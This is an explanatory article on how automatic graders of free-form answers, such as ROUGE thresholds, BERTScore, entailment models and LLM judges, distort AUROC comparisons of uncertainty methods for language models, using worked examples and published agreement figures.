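# How the Grading of Free-Form Answers Distorts Comparisons of Uncertainty Methods for Language Models

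## How a confidence estimator for free-form answers is tested

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a factual question, it nearly always produces a fluent answer, whether or not the answer is true. An uncertainty method, or confidence estimator, gives each answer a number estimating how likely it is to be wrong. A system with a good estimator can withhold doubtful answers, consult a source, or ask the user to clarify the question.

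Uncertainty has no true value to look up, so researchers test these methods indirectly, by comparing their estimates with whether the answers are correct. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 tested methods this way.

Each test item is a question from a dataset, such as "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?", paired with a reference answer, "Charles Darwin". The model answers, "Charles Darwin wrote it." The uncertainty method scores this answer without access to the reference. A grader then compares the answer with the reference and marks it correct or wrong. After hundreds or thousands of questions, a summary statistic measures how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and the method with the best statistic ranks first.

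The weak point of this test is the grader. For free-form answers it is usually a program rather than a person, and programs sometimes grade incorrectly. The statistic then measures how well a method predicts the program's grades, which differs slightly from how well it predicts the language model's errors.

### The scores

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, sort uncertainty methods by whether they need a single answer, several sampled answers, or training on graded answers.

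The simplest method needs one answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer y. Suppose the tokens "Charles", "Darwin", "wrote" and "it" had probabilities of 0.9, 0.98, 0.8 and 0.7. The product is 0.49, and its negative serves as the uncertainty score. The bare answer "Charles Darwin" would have come out at 0.88, although it names the same man, because every extra token multiplies in another factor below one. Perplexity averages this effect out over the n tokens:

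perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and higher values mean less certainty. The four-token answer has a perplexity of 1.19 and the two-token answer 1.06, so the gap between them is smaller but remains.

Other methods put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers vary. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers:

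H = −Σ p(y | x) · log p(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible answer, and nobody can list them all, so it has to be estimated from a few samples. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, draw ten samples and use each distinct string's share of them as its probability. Santilli and colleagues use the sequence probabilities instead, so two papers can use the same name for different numbers.

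Say the ten samples for the Darwin question are "Charles Darwin" four times, "Darwin" three times, "It was Charles Darwin" once and "Alfred Russel Wallace" twice. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.28 (with natural logarithms). Most of that is variation in wording. Semantic entropy removes it by first sorting the samples into groups that mean the same thing, and then taking the entropy over the groups:

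SE = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

The groups c are usually formed with an entailment model, a smaller network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Two answers share a group if each follows from the other. In the example, eight samples mean Darwin and two mean Wallace, so the semantic entropy is 0.50. The probability of a group can be its share of the samples, as here, or the summed sequence probabilities of its members. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, treat the two versions as separate methods. Ilia and Aziz also test a simpler, related measure called semantic confidence, which is the share of samples that do not contradict the answer. For Darwin it would be 0.8.

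A different approach is to put the question of correctness to the model itself. For P(True), the prompt contains the question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is (a) true or (b) false. The score comes from the probabilities of the two letters and not from the letter the model would write:

P(True) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is cruder. The model is prompted for a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the score. It works with any model that accepts text, whereas sequence probability and P(True) need token probabilities. The numbers are often too high, as Liang and colleagues note.

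The remaining methods need access to the model's insides. On the way to each token, a model computes long vectors of numbers, its hidden states. EigenScore, from a 2024 method called INSIDE, takes the hidden states of several sampled answers and looks at the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which show how widely the vectors scatter. Hoche and colleagues compute a closely related score from the cosine similarities between the vectors of m samples. With λ₁ to λₘ as the eigenvalues of that m-by-m matrix, the score is

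U = −Σ (λᵢ/m) · log(λᵢ/m)

U is zero when all the vectors point the same way, because one eigenvalue equals m and the rest are zero. It reaches its maximum, log m, when the vectors are all at right angles to each other, because every eigenvalue is then 1.

A trained probe is a small classifier on top of a hidden state h. In its plainest form it is a logistic regression,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

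where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Santilli and colleagues fit theirs to the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Training needs examples with grades, and these too normally come from an automatic grader, so the grader has a hand in the method as well as in the test.

### The grade

Grading a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing the letter the model picked with the letter in the answer key. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) make the same point about ordinary classification in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, since checking a prediction there means checking that two class labels are identical.

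Free-form answers have no complete answer key, because no list of references could hold every acceptable wording. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin wrote it" and "the English naturalist Charles Darwin, in 1859" can all be correct answers to the same question. Ilia and Aziz add that questions can be open-ended or leave out something needed to answer them, and that people may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in the common question-answering datasets are one or two words long, while Santilli and colleagues, following earlier work, told their models to reply "in a single brief but complete sentence". Such a reply almost never matches its reference character for character.

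So the grader has to judge whether two different strings agree in substance. Some graders count shared words, some measure the similarity of the texts, and others use an entailment model or another language model. Any of them can make a false rejection, marking a correct answer wrong, or a false acceptance, marking a wrong answer correct.

Experimenters must also choose which answer to grade. Most grade the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step. Others grade every sample and give the question the majority grade. The two grades can differ, since a model might name Wallace in its greedy answer and Darwin in most of its samples. The choice also affects how well the confidence score corresponds to what is graded. Sequence probability and P(True) describe one particular answer, whereas an entropy describes the whole spread of samples, which may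 not even include the greedy answer.

This choice may matter little in practice. Hoche and colleagues ran their comparison both ways, with 20 samples per question and 18 combinations of model and dataset. Majority grades gave slightly higher results for every method, but where they compared versions of the same method, the order stayed the same.

Graders are judged against human grades, and human graders also need rules. Ilia and Aziz did their own grading and counted an answer as correct if it contained at least one of the reference answers. They marked refusals and nonsense as wrong and did not check any further claims in the answer unless these were absurd. Under those rules, "Charles Darwin, in 1869" would pass, though the year is wrong.

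To measure how far two sets of grades agree, researchers generally use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned grades at random but kept its own overall rate of "correct" grades. For example, suppose that out of 100 answers, both graders accept 60, both reject 25, the first alone accepts 10, and the second alone accepts 5. They agree on 85%. The first accepts 70% overall and the second 65%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.56, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / 0.44, or about 0.66.

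The correction matters because most answers in a test may be correct. If 70% are, a program that marks every answer correct agrees with a person 70% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

Human graders do not reach a kappa of 1 with each other either. Ilia and Aziz had a second person regrade two sets of answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Kappa was 0.88 for trivia questions and 0.75 for questions that the dataset's makers had chosen for their ambiguity. Santilli and colleagues collected four human grades for each of 450 answers and used kappa to compare automatic graders with people.

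### The statistic

The last step is to measure how well the scores agree with the grades. The table has six invented answers, including the one about Darwin. The fourth column shows how ten samples split into groups by meaning, and the fifth shows the resulting semantic entropy.

| Question | Greedy answer | In truth | Samples by meaning | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? | Paris | correct | 10 | 0.00 |
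| Capital of Australia? | Sydney | wrong | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Author of *On the Origin of Species*? | Charles Darwin wrote it | correct | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Metal with the symbol W? | Tungsten | correct | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| Painter of *Guernica*? | Salvador Dalí | wrong | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| Year the Suez Canal opened? | 1871 | wrong | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.37 |

The usual statistic is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name it has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

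AUROC = P(uᵢ < uⱼ | answer i is correct, answer j is wrong)

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. Paris scores below all three wrong answers, so its three pairs are in the right order. Darwin and tungsten each score below Dalí and 1871 but above Sydney, so each adds two more. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect scores would give 1. Ties are common when a score comes from only ten samples, and by convention each tied pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

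A single grading error can change the AUROC even when the uncertainty method and its scores stay the same. If the grader wrongly accepts Sydney, four answers are graded correct and two wrong, all eight pairs are in order, and the AUROC rises to 1. If the grader instead wrongly rejects the Darwin answer for having too many words, six of eight pairs are in order and the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare perplexity, which ranges from 1 to infinity, with a stated confidence between 0 and 1 (after reversing the sign of one of them). Overstating confidence does not lower a model's AUROC as long as its right answers still rank above its wrong ones. Calibration measures whether the stated confidence matches the accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and it requires separate statistics.

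In practice, confidence estimates are used for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off and otherwise abstains. A system that answers every question in the table is wrong half the time. If it answers only when the uncertainty is below 0.65, it answers four of the six questions and gets one wrong, so its coverage (the share of questions it answers) is 67% and its error rate is 25%. A stricter cut-off of 0.40 leaves only Paris and Sydney, and the error rate rises to 50% because Sydney is wrong despite its low uncertainty.

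Each cut-off also lets through some share of the correct answers and some share of the wrong ones. Plotting the first share against the second for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, equals the pairwise probability. Some papers report results at a single cut-off. Ilia and Aziz, for instance, also report the error rate when the system answers 80% of the questions, and the share of questions it can answer with an error rate of 20%. These figures are computed from the same grades, so the same grading mistakes affect them.

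### Published practice

In October 2026 Ilia and Aziz published a survey of how researchers test confidence estimators. They searched titles in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the main computational-linguistics conferences, for keywords and found 600 papers from 2020 to March 2026. They narrowed these to 206 by reading the titles, then read the papers and kept the 67 that tested confidence estimates for generated text. Some papers used more than one kind of grader, so the shares for each kind add up to more than 100%.

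| Grader | Papers | Share of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 26 | 38.8% |
| Word overlap | 19 | 28.3% |
| Exact or fuzzy match | 14 | 20.9% |
| Semantic similarity | 11 | 16.4% |
| Human labels | 6 | 9.0% |
| Not identifiable | 7 | 10.4% |

Language models have become more common as judges. In Ilia and Aziz's full list, none of the seven papers from 2020 to 2022 used one, and all four from 2026 did. Grading also varied within categories. Among papers that graded with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures, some accepted an answer when its score exceeded 0.3, while others required 0.5 or 0.7. The judges included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and an open model with 8 billion parameters. Two papers that report an AUROC on the same dataset may therefore have defined a correct answer quite differently. Ilia and Aziz could not determine which grader seven of the papers used.

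The survey covers one archive, though a check of a small number of papers from elsewhere found the same habits. Similarly, only two of 14 well-known papers listed by Ielanskyi and colleagues, several of them from machine-learning conferences, relied on human grades.

AUROC was the most common statistic, appearing in 40 of the 67 papers (about 60%), while expected calibration error appeared in 26. Liang and colleagues found a similar preference in their larger survey, where 81 of the 146 papers on correctness reported only ranking measures such as AUROC.

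Of the 61 papers that Ilia and Aziz count as using automatic grades, only 14 (23%) compared those grades with human ones. Excluding the seven papers with an unidentifiable grader raises the share only to 26%. They report that even fewer papers checked the comparison of uncertainty methods that the grades were used to support.

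## Grading by word overlap and text similarity

The older graders all measure how similar an answer is to its reference, and researchers took most of them from other tasks, such as scoring summaries and translations. Santilli and colleagues say word-overlap graders are popular because they take few resources to run and have long been used in question answering. Exact match gives a yes or no directly, while the others return a number, so the experimenter chooses the score an answer must reach to count as correct.

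### What each grader measures

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually after lowercasing both and removing punctuation. It suits systems that copy a short phrase from a passage.

Token F1 serves the same kind of system but gives partial credit. It belongs to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, and ignores word order. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

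F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several references, the best match counts.

Chin-Yew Lin published the ROUGE measures in 2004 for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For an answer of n words and a reference of r words,

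P = LCS / n, R = LCS / r, F1 = 2 · LCS / (n + r)

The length of the answer, n, enters precision and F1 but not recall. Uncertainty papers normally use F1.

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, where both texts are usually full sentences. It is the geometric mean of the precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, lowered if the answer is shorter than the reference. A reference of one or two words contains no run of three, so BLEU is zero for every answer, even a perfect one, unless the program adds a smoothing constant. With one-word references, ROUGE-2 has the same problem, and ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L become the same measure. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that several ROUGE variants gave nearly the same grades, which they attribute to the short references, while BLEU and ROUGE-2 differed from the rest.

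BERTScore, from 2020, gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A neural network turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. Each token in the answer is then matched to the reference token with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Precision is the average of these highest similarities. Recall is the same average taken over the reference's tokens, each matched to its most similar token in the answer. F1 combines the two as before.

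Sentence-embedding similarity is coarser. An encoder such as Sentence-BERT, designed for fast search and clustering of sentences, turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Texts on the same subject tend to get similar vectors even if they contradict each other. This is useful for search, but in grading it can give a wrong answer a high score.

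Santilli and colleagues point out that researchers began using overlap measures for question answering when they trained each system on a particular dataset, so its answers had the same form as the references. A general-purpose language model has had no such training and tends to answer in sentences.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". One model answers "The capital of France is Paris" and another answers "Not Paris".

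The correct answer has six words, one of which matches. Its ROUGE-L precision is 1/6, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 · 1 / (6 + 1) = 2/7, or 0.286. At the common threshold of 0.3, the grader rejects it. "Not Paris" has only two words, so its F1 is 2/3, or 0.667, and it passes.

| Grader and threshold | "The capital of France is Paris" | "Not Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | rejected | rejected |
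| Token F1, 0.3 | 0.333, accepted | 0.667, accepted |
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.3 | 0.286, rejected | 0.667, accepted |
| ROUGE-L recall, 1.0 | 1.000, accepted | 1.000, accepted |

None of the four grades both answers correctly. Exact match rejects "Not Paris", but only because it rejects everything except the bare name. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1.0 accepts any answer that contains the reference's words in order, whatever surrounds them. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several candidates, as in "Lyon, Marseille or Paris".

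The correct sentence scores just over 0.3 on token F1 but below 0.3 on ROUGE-L because of the word "the". SQuAD's scoring program, which computes token F1, deletes articles before it counts words, so the sentence has five words instead of six.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives more ordinary failures than the contrived answer "Not Paris". Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference was "1813". Only one of the answer's twelve words matches, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.154. Asked for one element that a topographic map shows, a model answered "Elevation", which scores zero because the reference was "Relief". Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes", and the reference was "24 episodes". This answer is wrong but has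 an F1 of 0.5.

No threshold would grade all three answers correctly. Any threshold low enough to accept the sentence about 1813 would also accept the wrong number of episodes, because the wrong answer scores higher.

### Choosing a threshold

When an answer contains the whole reference, LCS equals r, and ROUGE-L F1 depends only on the two lengths. The answer reaches a threshold t if

n ≤ r · (2/t − 1)

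The table applies this formula to correct answers that include the reference word for word.

| ROUGE-L F1 threshold | Longest accepted answer, one-word reference | Longest accepted answer, two-word reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 65 words | 131 words |
| 0.07 | 27 words | 55 words |
| 0.1 | 19 words | 38 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 11 words |
| 0.5 | 3 words | 6 words |
| 0.7 | 1 word | 3 words |
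| 1.0 | 1 word | 2 words |

A threshold of 0.3 therefore limits correct answers to five words on some questions and eleven on others. A model that writes full sentences will often exceed these limits, while a terse model seldom will.

Published thresholds for ROUGE-L range from 0.1 to 1.0. Santilli and colleagues list four uncertainty papers that used 0.5 and two that tried several values in that range. They also list one paper that used a threshold of 0.3 for token F1 and one that used 0.9 for sentence-embedding similarity. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) cites another paper that used 0.5 for embedding similarity.

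Papers that use the same threshold can still apply it differently. Of the papers that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed, two required a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, while a third required at least 0.5. "It is Paris" scores exactly 0.5, so it passes only the third paper's test.

Researchers have also applied the 0.3 threshold to different measures. Janiak and colleagues used it with ROUGE-L and cited a 2024 paper on semantic entropy as the precedent, but Santilli and colleagues list that paper as using it with token F1. The same answer can score above 0.3 on one of these measures and below it on the other, as the sentence about Paris shows.

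Embedding scores have a different problem: they bunch together. Even unrelated words have some similarity, so BERTScore is rarely near zero, and the useful thresholds lie in a narrow band. Santilli and colleagues chose 0.8 because it agreed best with their human grades. Valjakka and colleagues found the best values at 0.84 and 0.85. For answers from Llama 3 8B, they also chose thresholds on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. These thresholds were 0.85 or 0.86, at most 0.01 from the best overall value, yet agreement with human grades fell from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.32.

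### Agreement with human grades

Santilli and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these graders with people. People graded 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 150 for each of three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Their instructions were to judge whether each answer had the same meaning as the reference, ignoring their own knowledge of the subject, and to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction.

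Two graders that use a trained model to compare the texts agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1.0. Most of the other overlap and embedding graders agreed poorly, and some had a kappa of about zero because their threshold gave nearly every answer the same grade. One would expect this from ROUGE-L F1 at the stricter thresholds, because the prompt had asked for a complete sentence.

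When Santilli and colleagues varied the thresholds, agreement changed sharply for ROUGE-L F1 and sentence embeddings, but much less for ROUGE-L recall. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were. Recall did well partly because the models in the test gave single, brief answers, which left little room to list alternatives.

Janiak and colleagues looked more closely at ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3. Three people graded each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to NQ-Open questions, counting refusals as wrong. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.80). The comparison also included an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

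In these results, precision and recall instead measure how well a grader finds wrong answers. Precision is the share of rejected answers that people also considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejected. The last two columns show the only set of counts that fits the published figures and the total of 200.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Correct answers rejected, of 130 | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 |
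|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 | 100 | 3 |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 24 | 3 |

The agreement figures match Cohen's kappa for these counts. ROUGE-L rejected 167 of the 200 answers, including almost every wrong one and 100 that people accepted. The paper's main text says ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations (fluent but false statements), whereas the table and the abstract both show low precision and high recall. The table is internally consistent, so the mistake is probably in the main text's wording.

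These error rates don't represent ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, in order to study how ROUGE fails. Not all 200 answers were such cases, though their appendix could be read that way. ROUGE-L rejected 167 answers and the judge rejected 91, so both rejected at least 58 of the same ones. The judge also accepted a larger share of the sample (55%) than of Mistral's answers on the full dataset (36% to 39%).

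The difference is in the same direction on the full dataset. When Mistral answered NQ-Open without seeing any examples, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of its answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so the two graded at least 31% of all the answers differently. Because the judge also makes mistakes, this figure measures disagreement, not just ROUGE's errors. Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most common mistake was rejecting correct answers because of their length. This bias can also distort comparisons between uncertainty methods.

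Valjakka and colleagues tested the similarity graders under more favorable conditions by searching for the threshold that best matched human grades. They used 900 answers, 300 from each of three models. Their human graders checked facts outside the reference where necessary and marked an answer wrong if it contained any false specific detail, even if the main answer was correct. The table shows the results at the best threshold for each model.

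| Grader | Model that answered | Best threshold | Kappa | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.403 | 15 | 70 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.483 | 27 | 44 |
| ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.412 | 6 | 83 |
| BERTScore | Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.387 | 38 | 52 |
| BERTScore | Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.486 | 56 | 21 |
| BERTScore | Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.415 | 34 | 54 |

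The best ROUGE-L thresholds are between a tenth and a quarter of the usual 0.3. Even at these values, kappa stays below 0.5, while two people who graded 300 of the answers reached 0.81. The kappas below 0.5 are optimistic, because Valjakka and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same answers they tested on. When they chose them on separate answers, kappa for ROUGE-L was between 0.35 and 0.47.

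More elaborate similarity measures did no better. Averaged over the three models, ROUGE-L and BERTScore both had a kappa of 0.43. METEOR, a translation measure that also matches synonyms, had 0.41. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text given the other, had 0.34 or 0.41 depending on which text was given.

Lowering the threshold also reversed the usual direction of ROUGE's errors. At 0.3, most errors are false rejections, because a correct sentence contains many words that a short reference lacks. The answers in this test were long, since the models were not told to be brief and could write about 100 tokens, so the threshold had to be much lower for ROUGE-L to accept the correct ones. At 0.03, however, a wrong answer can pass by sharing a single word with the reference. If a wrong answer of 50 words shares only "the" with a ten-word reference, its F1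 is 2/60, or 0.033.

Across the three models, ROUGE-L made 48 false rejections and 197 false acceptances at its best thresholds. People had marked about 400 of the 900 answers wrong, so ROUGE-L accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Some of these count as errors only because the human grading rule was strict. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" names the right city but adds a false date, which word overlap with "Paris" does not detect. Ilia and Aziz's more lenient rule would have accepted this answer.

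BERTScore's errors were mostly false rejections on Gemma's answers and false acceptances on the other two models' answers, though its thresholds were almost the same for all three. A correction that assumed the same typical error for every model would therefore fail on some of them.

### When these graders are adequate

Overlap graders have two advantages over LLM judges. They don't need a second language model, so grading thousands of answers takes very little compute. They are also repeatable, because anyone who scores the same two strings gets the same result. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that an LLM judge's grade can change with the prompt, the choice of judge, or a second run.

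Their errors also become less frequent when answers are as short as the references. If both are single words, exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L give the same grade at every threshold, and the length problem disappears. Putting examples in the prompt can shorten answers. Janiak and colleagues asked models to answer "as briefly as possible", first without examples and then with five examples that had answers such as "Paris" and "Seven". The table shows the percentage of answers that ROUGE-L (at a threshold of 0.3) and the judge each accepted.

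| Model and dataset | No examples: ROUGE-L | No examples: judge | Five examples: ROUGE-L | Five examples: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 24.2 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 20.2 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 58.8 | 71.1 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 7.8 | 39.0 | 20.9 | 35.8 |
| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | 5.8 | 25.3 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 29.0 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 69.7 |

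The examples narrowed the gap in every row. For Llama on NQ-Open, it fell from 19 percentage points to 1, but better grading is not the only reason. Llama also refused 692 of the 3,610 questions with examples, up from 139 without them, and both graders normally mark a refusal wrong. TriviaQA gives clearer evidence because Llama refused fewer than 100 questions there with or without examples, and the gap still fell from 12 points to 6.

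Two graders can accept a similar share of answers without accepting the same ones, so Janiak and colleagues also compared the grades answer by answer. They treated the judge's grades as correct and used AUROC to measure how well each similarity score separated accepted from rejected answers. For Llama, averaged over the three datasets, ROUGE's AUROC rose from 0.88 without examples to 0.92 with them, and BERTScore's rose from 0.77 to 0.85. BLEU's fell from 0.62 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because short answers contain few of the longer word sequences it counts.

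Janiak and colleagues report that models often ignored the instruction to answer briefly. Even with examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepted about 15 percentage points fewer of Mistral's answers than the judge did on both NQ-Open and TriviaQA. Experimenters using an overlap grader should therefore check the length of the answers as well as the wording of the prompt. Synonyms remain a problem even when answers are short, since "Elevation" still scores zero against "Relief". Datasets with several accepted references per question reduce this problem but cannot list every synonym.

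## Grading by entailment models and language-model judges

Word overlap cannot show that two different words mean the same thing, or that one changed digit makes an answer wrong. Researchers therefore also use language models as graders. These are either entailment models, like those that group samples for semantic entropy, or LLM judges, which are general-purpose models prompted for a verdict.

Entailment models and language-model judges can both recognise a paraphrase. They have difficulty with one-word references, because most answers contain more than the reference does and someone has to decide whether the extra material counts against the answer.

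### Entailment graders

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Many such models divide the probability among entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. The grader accepts an answer only if the probability of entailment reaches a cut-off such as 0.5, so it rejects neutral answers as well as contradictory ones.

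The grade also depends on which text serves as the premise. Suppose the reference is "The capital of France is Paris".

| Answer | Follows from the reference? | Does the reference follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes |
| Paris, on the Seine, is the capital of France | no | yes |
| Paris, on the Thames, is the capital of France | no | yes |
| Lyon is the capital of France | no | no |
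| France has a capital | yes | no |

When the reference is the premise, the grader rejects all added information, true or false, but accepts the uninformative statement that France has a capital. When the answer is the premise, the grader accepts any addition that leaves the main point intact, including the one about the Thames. The two directions roughly correspond to precision and recall in ROUGE-L. Only the first answer in the table would pass the two-way test that semantic entropy uses.

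Valjakka and colleagues tested the first direction on their 900 answers. Their entailment model had 11 billion parameters and was trained on six datasets of entailment, fact-checking and paraphrase. At a cut-off of 0.5, it accepted only 37 answers. It rejected 468 of the 499 answers that the human grader accepted, and accepted six of the 401 that the human grader rejected.

| Model that answered | Kappa, cut-off 0.5 | False rejections | False acceptances | Kappa, best cut-off (0.01) |
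|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.053 | 155 | 1 | 0.380 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.025 | 175 | 3 | 0.217 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.049 | 138 | 2 | 0.395 |

For each model, at least 98% of the errors were false rejections. Lowering the cut-off helped, but the best value was 0.01, at which the grader accepts even answers that it rates as almost certainly not following from the reference. Even then, it agreed with people no better than ROUGE-L did at its own best cut-off.

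The short references probably made the problem worse. The one-word premise "Paris" does not mention France, so strictly speaking it does not entail even "Paris is the capital of France". An experimenter could avoid this by combining the question and the reference into a full sentence.

AlignScore, published in 2023, is also a small model that compares two texts, but it was trained on question answering, paraphrase, fact verification, information retrieval, semantic similarity and summarization as well as entailment. It returns one score for how well the answer agrees with the reference, and Santilli and colleagues accepted answers that scored 0.5 or higher. In their comparison, AlignScore and a prompted judge agreed best with people, and moving AlignScore's cut-off changed its agreement relatively little.

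Neither study ran both graders on the same answers, so AlignScore's advantage over the entailment model, whose kappas were near zero, may be due as much to easier material as to broader training. The answers that Santilli and colleagues graded were brief and had little room for added detail, and their human graders were lenient about such detail.

### How researchers prompt a judge

To use an LLM judge, the experimenter writes instructions that define a correct answer, adds the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and has a program read the verdict from the judge's output. Experimenters can carry out each of these steps in different ways.

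Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, used one of the simplest language-model judges to test whether models can recognise why they cannot answer a question. The judge, GPT-4o mini, must output "Yes" if the answer matches or closely paraphrases any accepted answer, and "No" otherwise. The program treats any other output as an error. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero. The answering model must put its final answer in a marked box, and the judge receives only the contents of the box, which excludes the model's reasoning and most of its asides.

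*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, uses a more elaborate prompt. It gives GPT-4o mini the question, any accompanying passage, the accepted answers and, where the dataset has them, known wrong answers. The model writes a one-sentence reason and then labels the answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". Three worked examples in the prompt illustrate the labels.

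Under the prompt's rules, an answer is correct if it aligns with an accepted answer, and a hallucination if it aligns with a known wrong answer or "introduces fabricated facts". An answer that names the right person but adds a false date meets both conditions, and the prompt has no rule for which label takes priority. Li and colleagues describe the labels differently, counting "unsupported content" as hallucination. A true detail missing from the reference is unsupported but not fabricated, so the two wordings call for different grades.

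In an influential 2024 paper on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether an answer meant the same as the expected one. Santilli and colleagues reused that prompt with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. The prompt does not specify whether an answer with an extra fact still means the same.

### Support by the reference and factual correctness

Valjakka and colleagues turned this ambiguity into an explicit distinction. Treat an answer a as a set of separate claims c, and let R be the set of reference answers. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives sufficient evidence for a claim, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts the claim. Under the first criterion, support by the reference, a grader rejects an answer if any claim lacks support:

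reject_support(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c

Under the second, factual correctness, a grader rejects an answer only if it contains a contradiction or a specific false claim, such as a wrong name, date or number:

reject_fact(a, R) = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific and false

The formulas differ because a reference may neither support nor contradict a claim. Four answers to "What is the capital of France?", with the reference "Paris", show where this matters.

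| Answer | Support by the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | accept | accept |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | reject | reject |
| Lyon | reject | reject |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | reject | accept |

The answer that gives only the name makes one claim, which the reference supports. The answer with the founding date fails the first criterion because the date is not in the reference, and it fails the second because the date is false. "Lyon" contradicts the reference. The claim about the Seine is true but not in the reference, so that answer fails only the first criterion.

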